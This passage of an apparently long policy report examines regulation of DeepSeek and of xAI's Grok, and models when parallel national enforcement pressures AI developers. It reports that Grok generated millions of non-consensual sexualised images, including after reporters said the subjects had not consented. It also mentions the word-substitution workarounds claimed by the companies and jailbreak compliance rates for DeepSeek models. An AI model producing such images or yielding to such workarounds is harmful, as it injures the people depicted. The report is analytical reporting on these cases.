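The Berlin commissioner relied on the GDPR's rules for transferring data outside the EU, but the EDPB's guidelines say that those rules do not cover a foreign company that collects data directly from its users. Christakis therefore thinks the security rules, which the Garante used, were a better legal basis. The commissioner's argument is stronger if DeepSeek passes Europeans' prompts on to another Chinese company, as the PIPC found it had done with Koreans' prompts, because that would be a transfer between companies. Either way, she was asking two app stores to decide a question on which privacy lawyers disagree.

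Removal would have made the app harder to get in Germany, but the website would have remained available. If each national authority can send its own notices, the single market could also fragment, with Apple and Google removing an app in one EU country and keeping it in another under the same law.

### Bans on government devices

Many governments barred DeepSeek from their own systems in the same months. Lists of "DeepSeek bans" often mix these measures with privacy enforcement, though the grounds differ. The US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek on 24 January 2025, four days before the Garante sent its first question. The Pentagon blocked the service after discovering that staff had been using it for about two days. Australia, Taiwan, Japan, Canada, the Czech Republic and others followed with restrictions.

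A government that bans DeepSeek from its own devices is instructing its staff, so it does not have to prove that the company broke a law or get it to comply. For the same reason, DeepSeek can do little to get the ban lifted. The main worry is that Chinese authorities can legally demand data from Chinese companies, and DeepSeek cannot change that by rewriting its privacy notice. South Korea's foreign, defence, interior and trade ministries blocked DeepSeek while the PIPC was still negotiating, and the April settlement covered only the service offered to the public.

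American restrictions on DeepSeek were still expanding in October 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security banned it from federal civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State and Justice departments, and from their contractors (Woollacott, 2026, *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). Agencies must also remove what they had already installed. The ban covers any technology built with the help of DeepSeek's models, because the department fears that the models may contain malware or other security flaws.

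The Italian ban still seems to be in force. Christakis and Raj confirmed in January 2026 that it was, and the Garante has not since announced lifting it.

### When anyone can download the model

The privacy orders covered DeepSeek's app and website. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and run them. A hospital in Milan can therefore install R1 on its own servers without breaking the Italian ban. Its patients' data would stay in Milan, and the hospital would be responsible for it under the GDPR.

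Open weights partly solve the problem that worried regulators most, because a local copy of the model sends no data to China. Ko said in March 2025, while his office was investigating DeepSeek's app, that companies should be encouraged to use open-source models. India's technology minister similarly suggested hosting DeepSeek's model on Indian servers.

Other problems are in the weights themselves, so downloaded copies have them too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models on its own machines in 2025, so its results apply to the models rather than the Chinese servers. When testers used well-known methods of getting around safety training, the models complied with 94 to 100 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 5 to 12 percent for American models. They also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models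 did. A regulator could order DeepSeek to filter such answers in its app, but the order would not affect a downloaded copy in Milan.

The same limit applies to personal data inside the model. DeepSeek could honour a deletion request in its own chatbot and its next model, as OpenAI does, but it cannot recall the copies of R1 that others have downloaded. Even an order to destroy a model, such as the PIPC's in the Kakao Pay case, would reach only the developer's copy, so a developer can fix every copy only before releasing the weights.

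Regulators can still act against organisations that run the model in their country, but there may be many such organisations, and they may not be running the original version. By early 2026, a search for R1 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, returned more than 1,000 modified versions. Security researchers had found some that could run harmful code when loaded.

### Did regulation slow DeepSeek down?

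Downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960 percent in the nine months after R1's release, according to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek's market share was low in North America and Europe but 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba, 43 percent in Russia and 18 percent in Ethiopia. Christakis and Raj cite both sources and conclude that regulation partly held DeepSeek back in the West but had no discernible effect on its growth worldwide.

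The figures do not establish either half of that conclusion. The 960 percent figure is for downloads of model files, which mostly interest developers, while the Italian ban and the Korean suspension concerned a consumer chatbot. A developer in Rome could download R1 and add to the total without violating the Garante's ban. The figure also covers downloads worldwide, so it cannot show whether they would have grown even faster without the bans and warnings.

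Microsoft's estimates compare countries that differ in much more than regulation. DeepSeek did best where American services are restricted or unavailable, as in Russia and Cuba. It was free, which matters more in Ethiopia than in Germany, and some Chinese phones came with it installed. Europeans and Americans already had ChatGPT and its competitors. DeepSeek might have had a small share in Europe even if no regulator had written to it. Microsoft sells competing AI services, so it has an interest in warning about Chinese models, though that doesn't make its estimates wrong.

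Monthly figures for the chatbot's use in individual countries would be more informative. If use fell in Italy after 30 January 2025 but kept rising in Spain, where there was a complaint but no ban, Italy's ban would be a likely cause. South Korea offers an even better test because downloads there stopped and resumed on known dates.

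## What did the many actions against Grok's sexualised images achieve?

X and xAI restricted Grok's image tool twice in January 2026, before most regulators had opened a formal case. For about two weeks, users had been asking the chatbot to undress people in photographs, and it had posted millions of sexualised images on X. By mid-February, authorities in at least 14 countries and the European Commission had reacted. Their combined pressure probably hastened the first limits, which worked only partly. The formal cases have moved more slowly. Canada's privacy regulator found a breach in June but had no power to issue an order, and neither Britain's Ofcom nor the Commission had announced a decision by early December.

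### What the tool allowed

The fullest account of Grok comes from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). xAI and X Corp., the company that runs X, have belonged to the same group since March 2025. People could use Grok through a chatbot inside X, a standalone app and website, or by tagging the @Grok account in a public conversation. The chatbot and the standalone app show a picture only to the user who asked for it, unless that user shares a link. The @Grok account posts its pictures publicly in the thread.

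The account began generating images in March 2025 and editing them about a month later. In July, xAI introduced a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving a person's face when it changed the rest of a picture. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those other people had posted.

The companies told the Canadian regulator that "adversarial users" then got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss". AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European research group, disputes this, finding that simple requests were enough, such as asking Grok to put a woman in a bikini. In its sample, 95 percent of the posts that tagged @Grok were replies to someone else's post, and 83 percent of those making requests appeared to be men. The disagreement matters legally because a company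 can more easily excuse failing to stop a clever workaround than failing to block simple requests.

### How many images?

All the published figures come from samples. The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised, and scaled this up to about 3 million (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). The New York Times (2026) more conservatively estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41 percent of posts.

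The centre found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, Holyrood reports, and based its estimate of more than 23,000 on them. With so few images, chance alone could make the estimate about a fifth too high or too low, and misjudged ages could add to the error. The centre also did not examine the prompts or original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*.

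AI Forensics collected its own sample of 20,000 Grok images between 25 December and 1 January. Its report, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found people in minimal attire in 53 percent of them. About 2 percent of the images showed someone whom Google's Gemini model judged to be 18 or younger, though not necessarily in minimal attire.

These categories are wider than the legal ones. Australia's online-safety regulator said on 7 January that the images of children it had reviewed did not meet the country's legal threshold for child sexual abuse material. Some later accounts go further than the evidence by describing all 23,000 images as such material. Still, by these estimates Grok made sexualised pictures on a huge scale, and the companies did not deny to the Canadian regulator that the images existed. X said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts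 after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to count the images made in its standalone app.

### Who acted, and under which law?

The authorities worked under very different laws. Cyprus Mail listed most of their actions in mid-February 2026.

| Authority | Law or ground | Action | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, IT ministry | Obscene content | Notice on 2 January to remove images and report within 72 hours | Notice sent, January |
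| France, Paris prosecutor | Criminal law on child abuse images and image rights | Search of X's Paris office on 3 February, summons for Musk | Investigation continuing, March |
| Australia, eSafety Commissioner | Image-based abuse scheme | Investigation announced on 7 January | Under investigation, January |
| Indonesia, communications ministry | Anti-pornography law | Block by 12 January | Blocked, January |
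| Malaysia, communications regulator | Illegal content | Block by 12 January | Access restored by 23 January |
| Philippines, cybercrime investigators | Child safety | Block | Agreed on 21 January to restore access |
| Britain, Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Investigation from 12 January | Open without a finding, October |
| Britain, ICO | Data protection law | Separate inquiry | Opened early 2026 |
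| California, attorney general | Non-consensual sexual images | Investigation from 14 January | Opened January |
| Canada, privacy commissioner | Federal private-sector privacy law | Investigation from 15 January | Breach found in June, monitoring continues |
| Brazil, government and federal prosecutors | Fake sexualised content | 30 days from 20 January to stop the images | Deadline set, January |
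| European Commission | DSA | Investigation from 26 January | Undecided, December |
| Ireland, DPC | GDPR | Investigation from 17 February | Opened February |
| Japan, government | Inappropriate images | Inquiry into X | All options open, February |

Cases that had just opened in January or February may have progressed since the dates in the last column. Italy's Garante also warned that undressing real people with AI could break privacy law and sometimes criminal law, and Spain's government asked prosecutors to investigate X, Meta and TikTok over AI-generated child abuse images.

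European authorities can act against X more easily than against Clearview or DeepSeek. X's European headquarters are in Ireland, so its lead authority is the DPC, which had already taken X to court over Grok's training data. X also has an office in Paris, which prosecutors could search. They had also ordered Musk to answer questions in April.

The EU cases overlap less than they appear to. When the Commission opens formal proceedings, national authorities lose their power to enforce the DSA over the same suspected breaches, according to the Commission's announcement as published in IT-Online. Ireland's media regulator takes part in the Commission's investigation instead of running its own. But this rule covers only the DSA, so it did not stop the Irish privacy case or the French criminal one.

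### What X and xAI changed

| Date | Change | Official steps already taken |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December | Companies start searching for and removing images | None reported |
| 8–9 January | Only paying users can get images from @Grok; xAI blocks some prompts to the account | Indian notice, French accusation, Ofcom's deadline, criticism from the Commission |
| 14 January | Blocks extended to the chatbot on X and the standalone app; restrictions by country | Ofcom's investigation, blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia |
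| 21–23 January | Assurances to the Philippines, further safety measures for Malaysia | National blocks |
| By June | New filters; free users can no longer make images in the standalone app's Imagine tab | Canada's investigation |
| By October | X repairs gaps in its age checks for pornography | Ofcom raises the problem with X |

TechSpot found that the limit to paying users only stopped free users from asking @Grok for pictures in public replies. They could still edit images on X's desktop site or by pressing on a picture in X's app. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January that the standalone Grok app also remained free. Paying users had made 22 percent of the images in AI Forensics' earlier sample, so the measure alone would have let a substantial group continue.

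X announced on 14 January that the @Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would stop users from generating such pictures, but only in countries where they are illegal. xAI did not name the countries, but TechSpot reported that Britain was one of them.

The companies gave the Canadian regulator a slightly different timeline. They said that xAI blocked requests to @Grok for sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images) of identifiable people on 8 January, six days before the public announcement, and that they applied the same measures to the other two versions of Grok for all users on 14 January. This account describes a global fix, which is hard to reconcile with an announcement that restricted some images only where they were illegal. The two statements may have covered different kinds of image, such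 as explicit pictures in one and people in underwear in the other.

### Did the regulators cause the changes?

The blocks and the formal investigations came too late to explain the first restriction. By 8 January, X had received India's notice, and France had called the images "clearly illegal" (Bloomberg Law, *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal*, 2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had also called them illegal on 5 January (Fortune, 2026). Ofcom had contacted X the same day and set a deadline of 9 January (Mann, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, 2026).

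The dates cannot show whether official pressure or bad publicity led to the first restrictions, because both came within a few days and pushed the same way. The restrictions coincided with Ofcom's deadline, which suggests that official pressure played a part, but the companies say they activated their crisis procedure on 28 December, before any known official step. They also faced bad publicity, including AI Forensics' first report on 5 January and a Wired article on 7 January about explicit material on the standalone site. Official pressure may have affected how quickly the companies acted more than whether they acted, since they took over ten days to introduce technical limits after noticing the problem.

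The restrictions by country are better evidence that law mattered. X blocked pictures only in countries where they were illegal. Bad publicity does not explain that pattern, because it gives a company a reason to remove a feature everywhere, or at least wherever newspapers are complaining. National laws therefore shaped this change, but it is less clear whether it depended on any particular investigation. Ofcom had opened its case two days earlier, and Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok.

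The Canadian, Irish and Commission cases all opened after 14 January, so they cannot have caused the main changes, although X may have expected the cases. On 8 January, for example, the Commission had extended an order requiring X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

The clearest bargains were in Southeast Asia. The Philippines agreed to restore access to Grok after xAI promised to remove the image-manipulation tools that had raised concerns about children. Malaysia restored access after X added safety measures. Both governments controlled access that the company wanted, as Italy did when it banned OpenAI's ChatGPT. But they lifted their blocks within two weeks, and it is uncertain how much they got in return. xAI had not removed Grok Imagine worldwide, because it was still running in June, when Canada's regulator advised the companies to suspend it. xAI may have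 removed some functions only in the Philippines.

One later change has a documented cause, though it concerned X's age checks and not Grok itself. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that accounts without a verified age could sometimes open pornography. Ofcom found the fault using its formal powers to gather information, which journalists and campaign groups do not have, and X made changes immediately after Ofcom raised it.

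### Did the changes work?

The public @Grok account improved quickly. When AI Forensics sampled its images again on 13 and 14 January, the share showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10 percent. The sampling took place before or just as X announced its second set of restrictions, so the first set probably caused most of the drop. The timing also supports the companies' statement that xAI had begun blocking prompts on 8 January.

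Some of the fall could reflect a change in users, because after the restriction virtually all the images came from paying users, who may ask for different pictures than free users do. But a drop from half to under a tenth is too large to dismiss, and AI Forensics thought that X had introduced some safeguards.

Images already online were harder to remove. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still public on X. Even when X deleted a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

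Outside the public account, Grok remained easy to misuse. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine reporters gave the chatbot prompts after X had announced its restrictions. The reporters told it that the people in the photographs had not consented. Malwarebytes, a security company, reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and for 29 of 43 five days later. In 31 of those first 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was vulnerable or that the pictures would humiliate them. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests.

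The success rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, but with so few prompts, the difference could be due to chance. The reporters also wrote their requests to test the system's limits, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. The rivals' refusals are stronger evidence because they show that a company could prevent much of this with existing methods.

AI Forensics also analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity. Some included deepfakes of politicians or people who might have been minors, and the group reported these to the French authorities. It saw a growing difference between the public account on X and the standalone product, where the images were far more explicit. If users moved from X to the standalone product, the fall on X overstates the improvement.

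X told the Canadian regulator in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It did not give the original number, and xAI gave no figures for the standalone app. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that Grok was still hosting such images and that users were sharing them on X. One of the women in them was Ashley St. Clair, who had sued xAI in January and is the mother of one of Musk's children. This report shows that some images were still available, but not how common they were.

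### What did Canada's regulator find?

On 11 June 2026 Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, published the only full findings among the major cases. He first had to show that Canadian law applied, using the "real and substantial connection" test that Clearview had contested in British Columbia. This was much simpler than in Clearview's case because X had about 8.8 million daily users in Canada, Grok had about 1.3 million, and both companies earned money from Canadian subscribers.

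Canadian law requires consent for the use of personal information. Dufresne decided that a fake image of a recognisable person counts as that person's personal information. The companies needed express consent because the images were sexual, could cause serious harm and were not something a person would expect to result from posting a holiday photo. They admitted that they had no process for getting it.

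X and xAI argued that users were responsible because they choose the photo and write the prompt, and do so for personal or artistic purposes that the law does not cover. Dufresne answered that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business, so they had to ensure there was consent. It would have been odd if the companies, which were best placed to prevent the images, had no duty to the people in them.

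The second breach would have remained even if the companies had obtained some people's consent. Under Canadian law, a company may use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Dufresne accepted that X and xAI had a legitimate interest in offering an image generator, but not one that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The companies could have kept the product's benefits at a similar cost by building strong safeguards before release. They could not use the difficulty of checking consent on a large social network as an excuse, because they had created that difficulty.

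The commissioner also examined X's and xAI's privacy impact assessments, in which companies work out a product's privacy risks. X had assessed Aurora, the image model that Grok used from December 2024, but did not add its successor, Grok Imagine, until March 2026, eight months after its release and more than two months after the scandal began. In the update, X cited the events of December as evidence that its response procedure was effective. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, reasoning that the account processed no new data. Dufresne thought the account needed its own assessment because it publishes its pictures to everyone in a thread. xAI had foreseen that someone might use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but rated the risk as low.

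He made five recommendations:

1. Suspend Grok Imagine on all products until the companies can show that their safeguards work.
2. Set up a formal process within six months for anticipating privacy problems in new products.
3. Provide an independent audit of the safeguards every year until the problem is fully resolved.
4. Show within six months that they regularly look for sexualised deepfakes, even when there has been no incident.
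5. Report within three months on better warnings for users and better ways to report and assess problems.

The companies disagreed with Dufresne's conclusions and refused to suspend the tool, saying that their new safeguards made this unnecessary. They accepted his other four recommendations and promised quarterly reports with statistics. Dufresne replied that they had described what the safeguards were meant to do but had not demonstrated that the safeguards did it. He therefore classified the complaint as well-founded and unresolved.

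As in the Clearview case, the federal commissioner could do little more. He has asked for the power to issue orders and impose fines, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). X and xAI's response fits this weakness, since they agreed to every measure that produces documents and refused the only one that would have taken a product away from users. The audits and quarterly reports could still be valuable because the other evidence on Grok's safeguards consists of small outside tests and the companies' own statements. Regulators elsewhere could also use the audits if Canada shares or publishes them.

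### Why Ofcom and the Commission had not decided

Ofcom has much stronger powers. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site or make advertisers withdraw from it. Before imposing any penalty, though, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond, and it had not issued that notice as of October.

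The investigation has narrowed. On 3 February, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users encounter one another's content, and it treats an AI-generated image posted on X like any other post. But the law firm Katten explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot if users interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot produce pornography. Ofcom then tested X and Grok in February and March, using its own accounts and devices.

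On 14 October, after X had repaired its age checks, Ofcom dropped the parts of the case about protecting children from harmful content to concentrate on illegal content. It made no finding on those parts and may return to them. Narrowing the case in return for a quick repair is a sensible use of an investigator's time if the rest then moves faster. Ofcom said it would publish another update before the end of the year.

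The Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network, as the DSA requires of the largest platforms. X may also have needed to submit a special report before introducing the new functions, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission can impose interim measures if X does not make meaningful changes.

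Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In one of them, X acknowledged the danger of child abuse material on its platform but rated it as low. Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a closely related system, so X had to include it. This seems right for @Grok, which posts directly on X. The argument is harder to apply to people who use only the standalone app, and AI Forensics warns that Grok's own website and apps are outside the DSA.

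The two strongest online-safety cases therefore focus on the social network, although the most explicit images came from the standalone product. Privacy law doesn't have this gap: Canada's findings applied equally to both companies and all three versions of Grok, and Ireland's DPC is examining how Grok handles personal data.

In the first half of 2026, the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million, partly because Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about e-commerce instead of studying its own service (Sarah K, 2026, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*). By that standard, X would struggle to defend reports that omit Grok entirely.

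### The free-speech objection

Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the American administration on Europe to enforce the DSA less. The free-speech case for such pressure is that a European or British regulator should not decide what Americans can create and read. A regulator could end up doing so if a company responds to one country's law by changing its product everywhere.

Regulators reply that they protect only their own residents. Platforms can protect people in Britain without stopping users elsewhere from seeing the same content, according to nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. X's restrictions by country show that this is technically possible. Local restrictions answer the objection about foreign speech, but they leave part of the harm in place. If a user in Texas digitally undresses a woman from Leeds in a photo, a British restriction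 may keep the picture from British viewers, but people in the rest of the world can still see it.

The strength of the objection depends on the kind of image. It is weak for sexual images of children, which, as Vergnolle notes, are the most clearly illegal. It is stronger for images of politicians, because some people would defend a mocking picture of a minister as satire. About 6 percent of the images in AI Forensics' first sample showed public figures, a third of them politicians. AI Forensics wants the law to also cover some images that are not explicit, such as one that removes a Muslim woman's headscarf. Such a rule could protect people from humiliation, but regulators would have to make harder judgments about what users may express.

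### Did Europe need a new law?

The EU responded to the scandal with legislation as well as investigations. Its ban on AI "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude or sexual images of real people, has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, as The National Law Review reported in July.

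Vergnolle questions whether adding rules is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones, such as the DSA's duty to assess risks. In Vergnolle's view, the company removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. A company that ignored one duty may well ignore another, and a new ban would not speed up the Commission's open case. xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models, which includes identifying risks from child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. AI Forensics argued in January that the EU's AI Office could investigate on that basis.

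The argument is persuasive for X but weaker for the standalone Grok app. A duty on large platforms cannot do much about an image that a user makes on Grok's own website and sends privately to a classmate. A rule about AI systems can apply to that image directly, without anyone having to decide whether Grok is part of a social network.

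## When do separate actions add up, and when do they cancel out?

Orders from several countries add up when complying separately in each country would be expensive for the developer and each authority can impose serious penalties for refusal. They cancel out when the developer can switch off a feature in one country after another, or when no authority can collect its fines. Regulators may also do less when they expect others to act.

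### A simple model of the developer's choice

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. Several countries order a developer to change its product. In each country, the developer chooses the cheapest of three options: making a local fix, leaving the market, or ignoring the order and paying the penalty that the authority is likely to collect. It makes one global fix that satisfies every order only if that costs less than the cheapest options for each country added together.

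The likely penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of collecting it, so a fine of €20 million with a 20 percent chance of collection counts as €4 million. Suppose three countries act and the costs, in millions of euros, are as follows:

| Country | Local fix | Leaving | Ignoring the order | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 4 | 4 (ignore) |
| B | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 (leave) |
| C | 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 (local fix) |

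In an example with three countries, A, B and C, a global fix would cost the developer 8. If only A acts, the developer ignores the order at a cost of 4. If any two countries act, avoiding the fix costs at most 7, so the developer still doesn't make it. If all three act, avoiding it costs 9, so the developer chooses the global fix, which also protects people in countries that ordered nothing. If C then drops its case before the developer has made the fix, the cost of avoiding it falls back to 7, and the developer ignores A's order and withdraws from B.

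If a local fix instead costs 1 in every country, the total is 3, and the developer does not make the global fix. The three regulators may be content because their own residents are protected, but nobody else is. If the cost falls to 1 only in A, the total is 6, and the developer again does not make the global fix. A gets its local fix, but B loses the product, when the global fix would have given it a better one.

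A regional fix can also replace a global one. If one change costing 5 satisfies both A and B, the developer pays 7 in total, including the local fix for C, which is again less than the 8 a global fix would cost. OpenAI did something like this when it opened its objection form to all of Europe.

Orders from different regulators don't add up if the company can ignore each one at no cost. Clearview had no acknowledged European customers to lose and has paid none of its European fines, so ignoring each country's order cost it almost nothing.

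Orders that arrive together put more pressure on a developer than the same orders spread over three years, as the Clearview decisions were. If A and B act years before C, the developer may have already paid A's fine and written off its investment in B. It cannot recover that money, so when C's order arrives, it compares 8 with 2.

The model leaves out publicity and any commercial benefit from a safer product, both of which make a global fix more attractive. It also assumes that one change can satisfy every order.

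### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, calls the EU's power to set standards for companies worldwide the "Brussels effect". Companies adopt EU rules to keep access to the European market, then often apply them elsewhere to avoid running several systems. In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for this effect:

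- The market is large.
- The state has the institutions to regulate it.
- The state has the political will to make strict rules.
- The rules concern something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
- Companies cannot, or do not want to, split their conduct or production by market.

Most of these conditions correspond to costs in the model. A large market of consumers who stay put makes it expensive for a company to leave, and capable institutions make a penalty more likely. If the company cannot split its product by market, a local fix costs about as much as a global one.

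Bradford says the last condition best explains why companies sometimes follow one standard and sometimes several. The obstacle to following several may be legal, as with a worldwide merger, which cannot go ahead in only some countries. It may also be technical, or economic, because separate versions lose the savings of large-scale production. Some companies could offer separate versions but prefer not to suggest to customers elsewhere that Europeans deserve better.

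When all five conditions hold, one regulator is enough, and weaker demands from other regulators add little. Parallel enforcement matters more when no single market is valuable enough to justify a global fix. Parallel enforcement can happen even inside the EU if the developer has no lead authority, as DeepSeek's case suggested.

Christakis and Raj argue that DeepSeek's growth undermines the assumption that controlling access to rich markets gives regulators enough power, because the company could treat Western markets as optional. This is consistent with Bradford's theory, which concerns companies that need the European market. DeepSeek apparently did not need it.

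### How easily can a developer split an AI product by country?

Whether separate actions add up or cancel out depends on how early in production the developer has to make the required changes. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes a system that "forks" into separate versions. A developer may have to train and maintain two models if a rule requires different training data, but one model can serve everyone if a filter or an on-screen notice is enough. Tesla, for example, reduced its Autopilot functions in Europe through a software update to comply with a 2018 rule change, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

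A developer that offers separate versions must also know where its users are. Siegmann and Anderljung expect this to be cheap, because checking a user's IP address or selling through a national app store would usually be enough. This fits X's decision to restrict Grok's pictures only in countries where they were illegal.

A regulator that wants a global fix might therefore order changes to training, which makes a local fix expensive but still possible. The developer can also leave the country or refuse to comply, as Clearview did, even though its database is about as hard to split by country as an AI product can be.

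Companies apply some remedies only locally, even when the software could easily run everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of content moderators. Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 of them, according to a 2021 report, and a company needs more as it gains users unless it can automate their work. An order for human review of images would therefore cost much more to apply worldwide than an order for an automatic filter.

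Evidence from ordinary websites shows that companies vary some practices by country but not others. In *The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices*, van Eijk, Asghari and colleagues (2021) tested 1,500 European, American and Canadian sites, visiting each one from 18 countries. Whether a site showed a cookie notice depended largely on its domain ending, such as .de or .ca, and generally not on the visitor's location. Most sites therefore seemed to apply the same rules to all visitors, though not necessarily Europe's rules.

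Other studies found more splitting by region. Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects*, tracked the privacy policies of almost 700 webpages around the time the GDPR took effect and found that most American services gave Europeans better protection than they gave Americans. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, loaded the same 525 popular sites from ten countries. On average, the sites connected to 50.5 percent fewer trackers for visitors in Germany or Spain than for visitors outside the EU. Yet 28 percent of the sites showed cookie banners in all ten countries. Yu and colleagues call this a moderate Brussels effect but mainly a "Brussels shield", which protects people inside the EU.

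These findings are compatible, because a banner costs a site little, whereas removing trackers worldwide would probably reduce its advertising income. Companies seem to apply the cheap parts of compliance worldwide and keep the expensive parts local. Websites are easier to vary by country than trained models, so the studies are a better guide to filters and opt-out buttons than to training.

### Overlap as insurance

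When there are several regulators, one can act if another is short of staff or too close to the company. Suppose ten regulators each have an independent 20 percent chance of acting against a harmful product. The chance that none acts is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so the chance that at least one acts is about 89 percent.

Enforcement by more than one country can guard against leniency, because a government may well go easy on an important national company and a foreign authority has less reason to. Norway, for example, fined its own oil company, Statoil, $3 million for bribing Iranian officials. The US Department of Justice then pursued Statoil, which had shares listed in America, and the company paid another $10.5 million and had to hire an independent compliance consultant. Brewster (2025) cites the case in *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements*, a study of the Foreign Corrupt Practices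 Act (FCPA), the American law against bribing foreign officials.

The figure of 0.89 is correct only if the regulators act independently. If all ten copy one leader, they act only when it does, and the probability falls to 0.2. If they form two groups of five, each with its own leader, the probability is 0.36. Regulators that share a mistaken legal theory or rely on the same faulty test may all miss the same problem too.

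*Redundant Public-Private Enforcement*, an article by a Cornell law professor on overlapping public and private lawsuits in America, recommends overlap only among diverse enforcers, who can correct one another's errors and pool their resources and information. Ting (2003) reaches a compatible result in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, using a mathematical model of a government that gives several agencies the same task. In the model, extra agencies can help when their aims differ from the government's, but they help less if even one agency already has roughly the same aims as the government.

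However, copying helps when a global fix needs several orders at once. In the example with countries A, B and C, all three had to act. If each acts independently with a probability of 0.2, the chance that all three act is 0.008. If B and C always follow A, the chance is 0.2, or 25 times as high. Regulators that follow one another are therefore more likely to produce enough combined pressure to solve a problem, although independent regulators are more likely to notice it.

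Bradford describes this kind of following in competition law. An EU investigation can alert other governments to a violation and save poorer ones much of the cost of investigating it, which leads to "copycat" cases. Ideally, regulators would look for problems independently and then support whichever regulator finds one.

Having many regulators also makes a mistaken ban more likely. If each of ten regulators independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly banning a harmless product, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 percent. A mistaken ban does less damage if it stays local, so cheap local fixes limit the effect of a bad order, though they also weaken pressure for a good global change.

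Having more regulators also doesn't necessarily mean that more companies are investigated. Dishman finds in *Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions* that US federal agencies, state attorneys general and private litigants are often drawn to the same large, rich companies. Repeated actions may be necessary to deter those companies, but they do not help if the worst product comes from a developer nobody has noticed. Much the same could happen in AI if a dozen regulators investigate a famous chatbot and all of them overlook an obscure one.

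### Leaving the work to others

Regulators may act less often when others could act instead. If the presence of nine others reduces each regulator's chance of acting from 20 to 5 percent, the chance that at least one of the ten acts falls from 89 to 40 percent. If each regulator's chance falls to 2 percent, the chance that at least one acts is 18 percent, which is lower than the 20 percent chance that a single regulator would act if it knew no other would.

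Bribery law shows how this can happen. For about two decades, Brewster writes, most governments left foreign bribery to the United States, which could prosecute any company with shares on an American exchange. Those governments cooperated with American prosecutors but generally did not enforce strongly themselves. Then, in February 2025, a presidential order suspended enforcement of the American law, and new guidelines followed in June. Countries that had relied on American prosecutors suddenly had much less protection.

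The incentive to wait is strongest when regulators share what they find. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* models several legislators who oversee one government agency. Each pays for its own inquiries, but all of them learn the results, so together they may investigate less than their common interest requires. Data protection authorities have a similar incentive. If Portugal's authority expects Italy's to publish a thorough decision about a chatbot, it can read that decision instead of paying for its own investigation.

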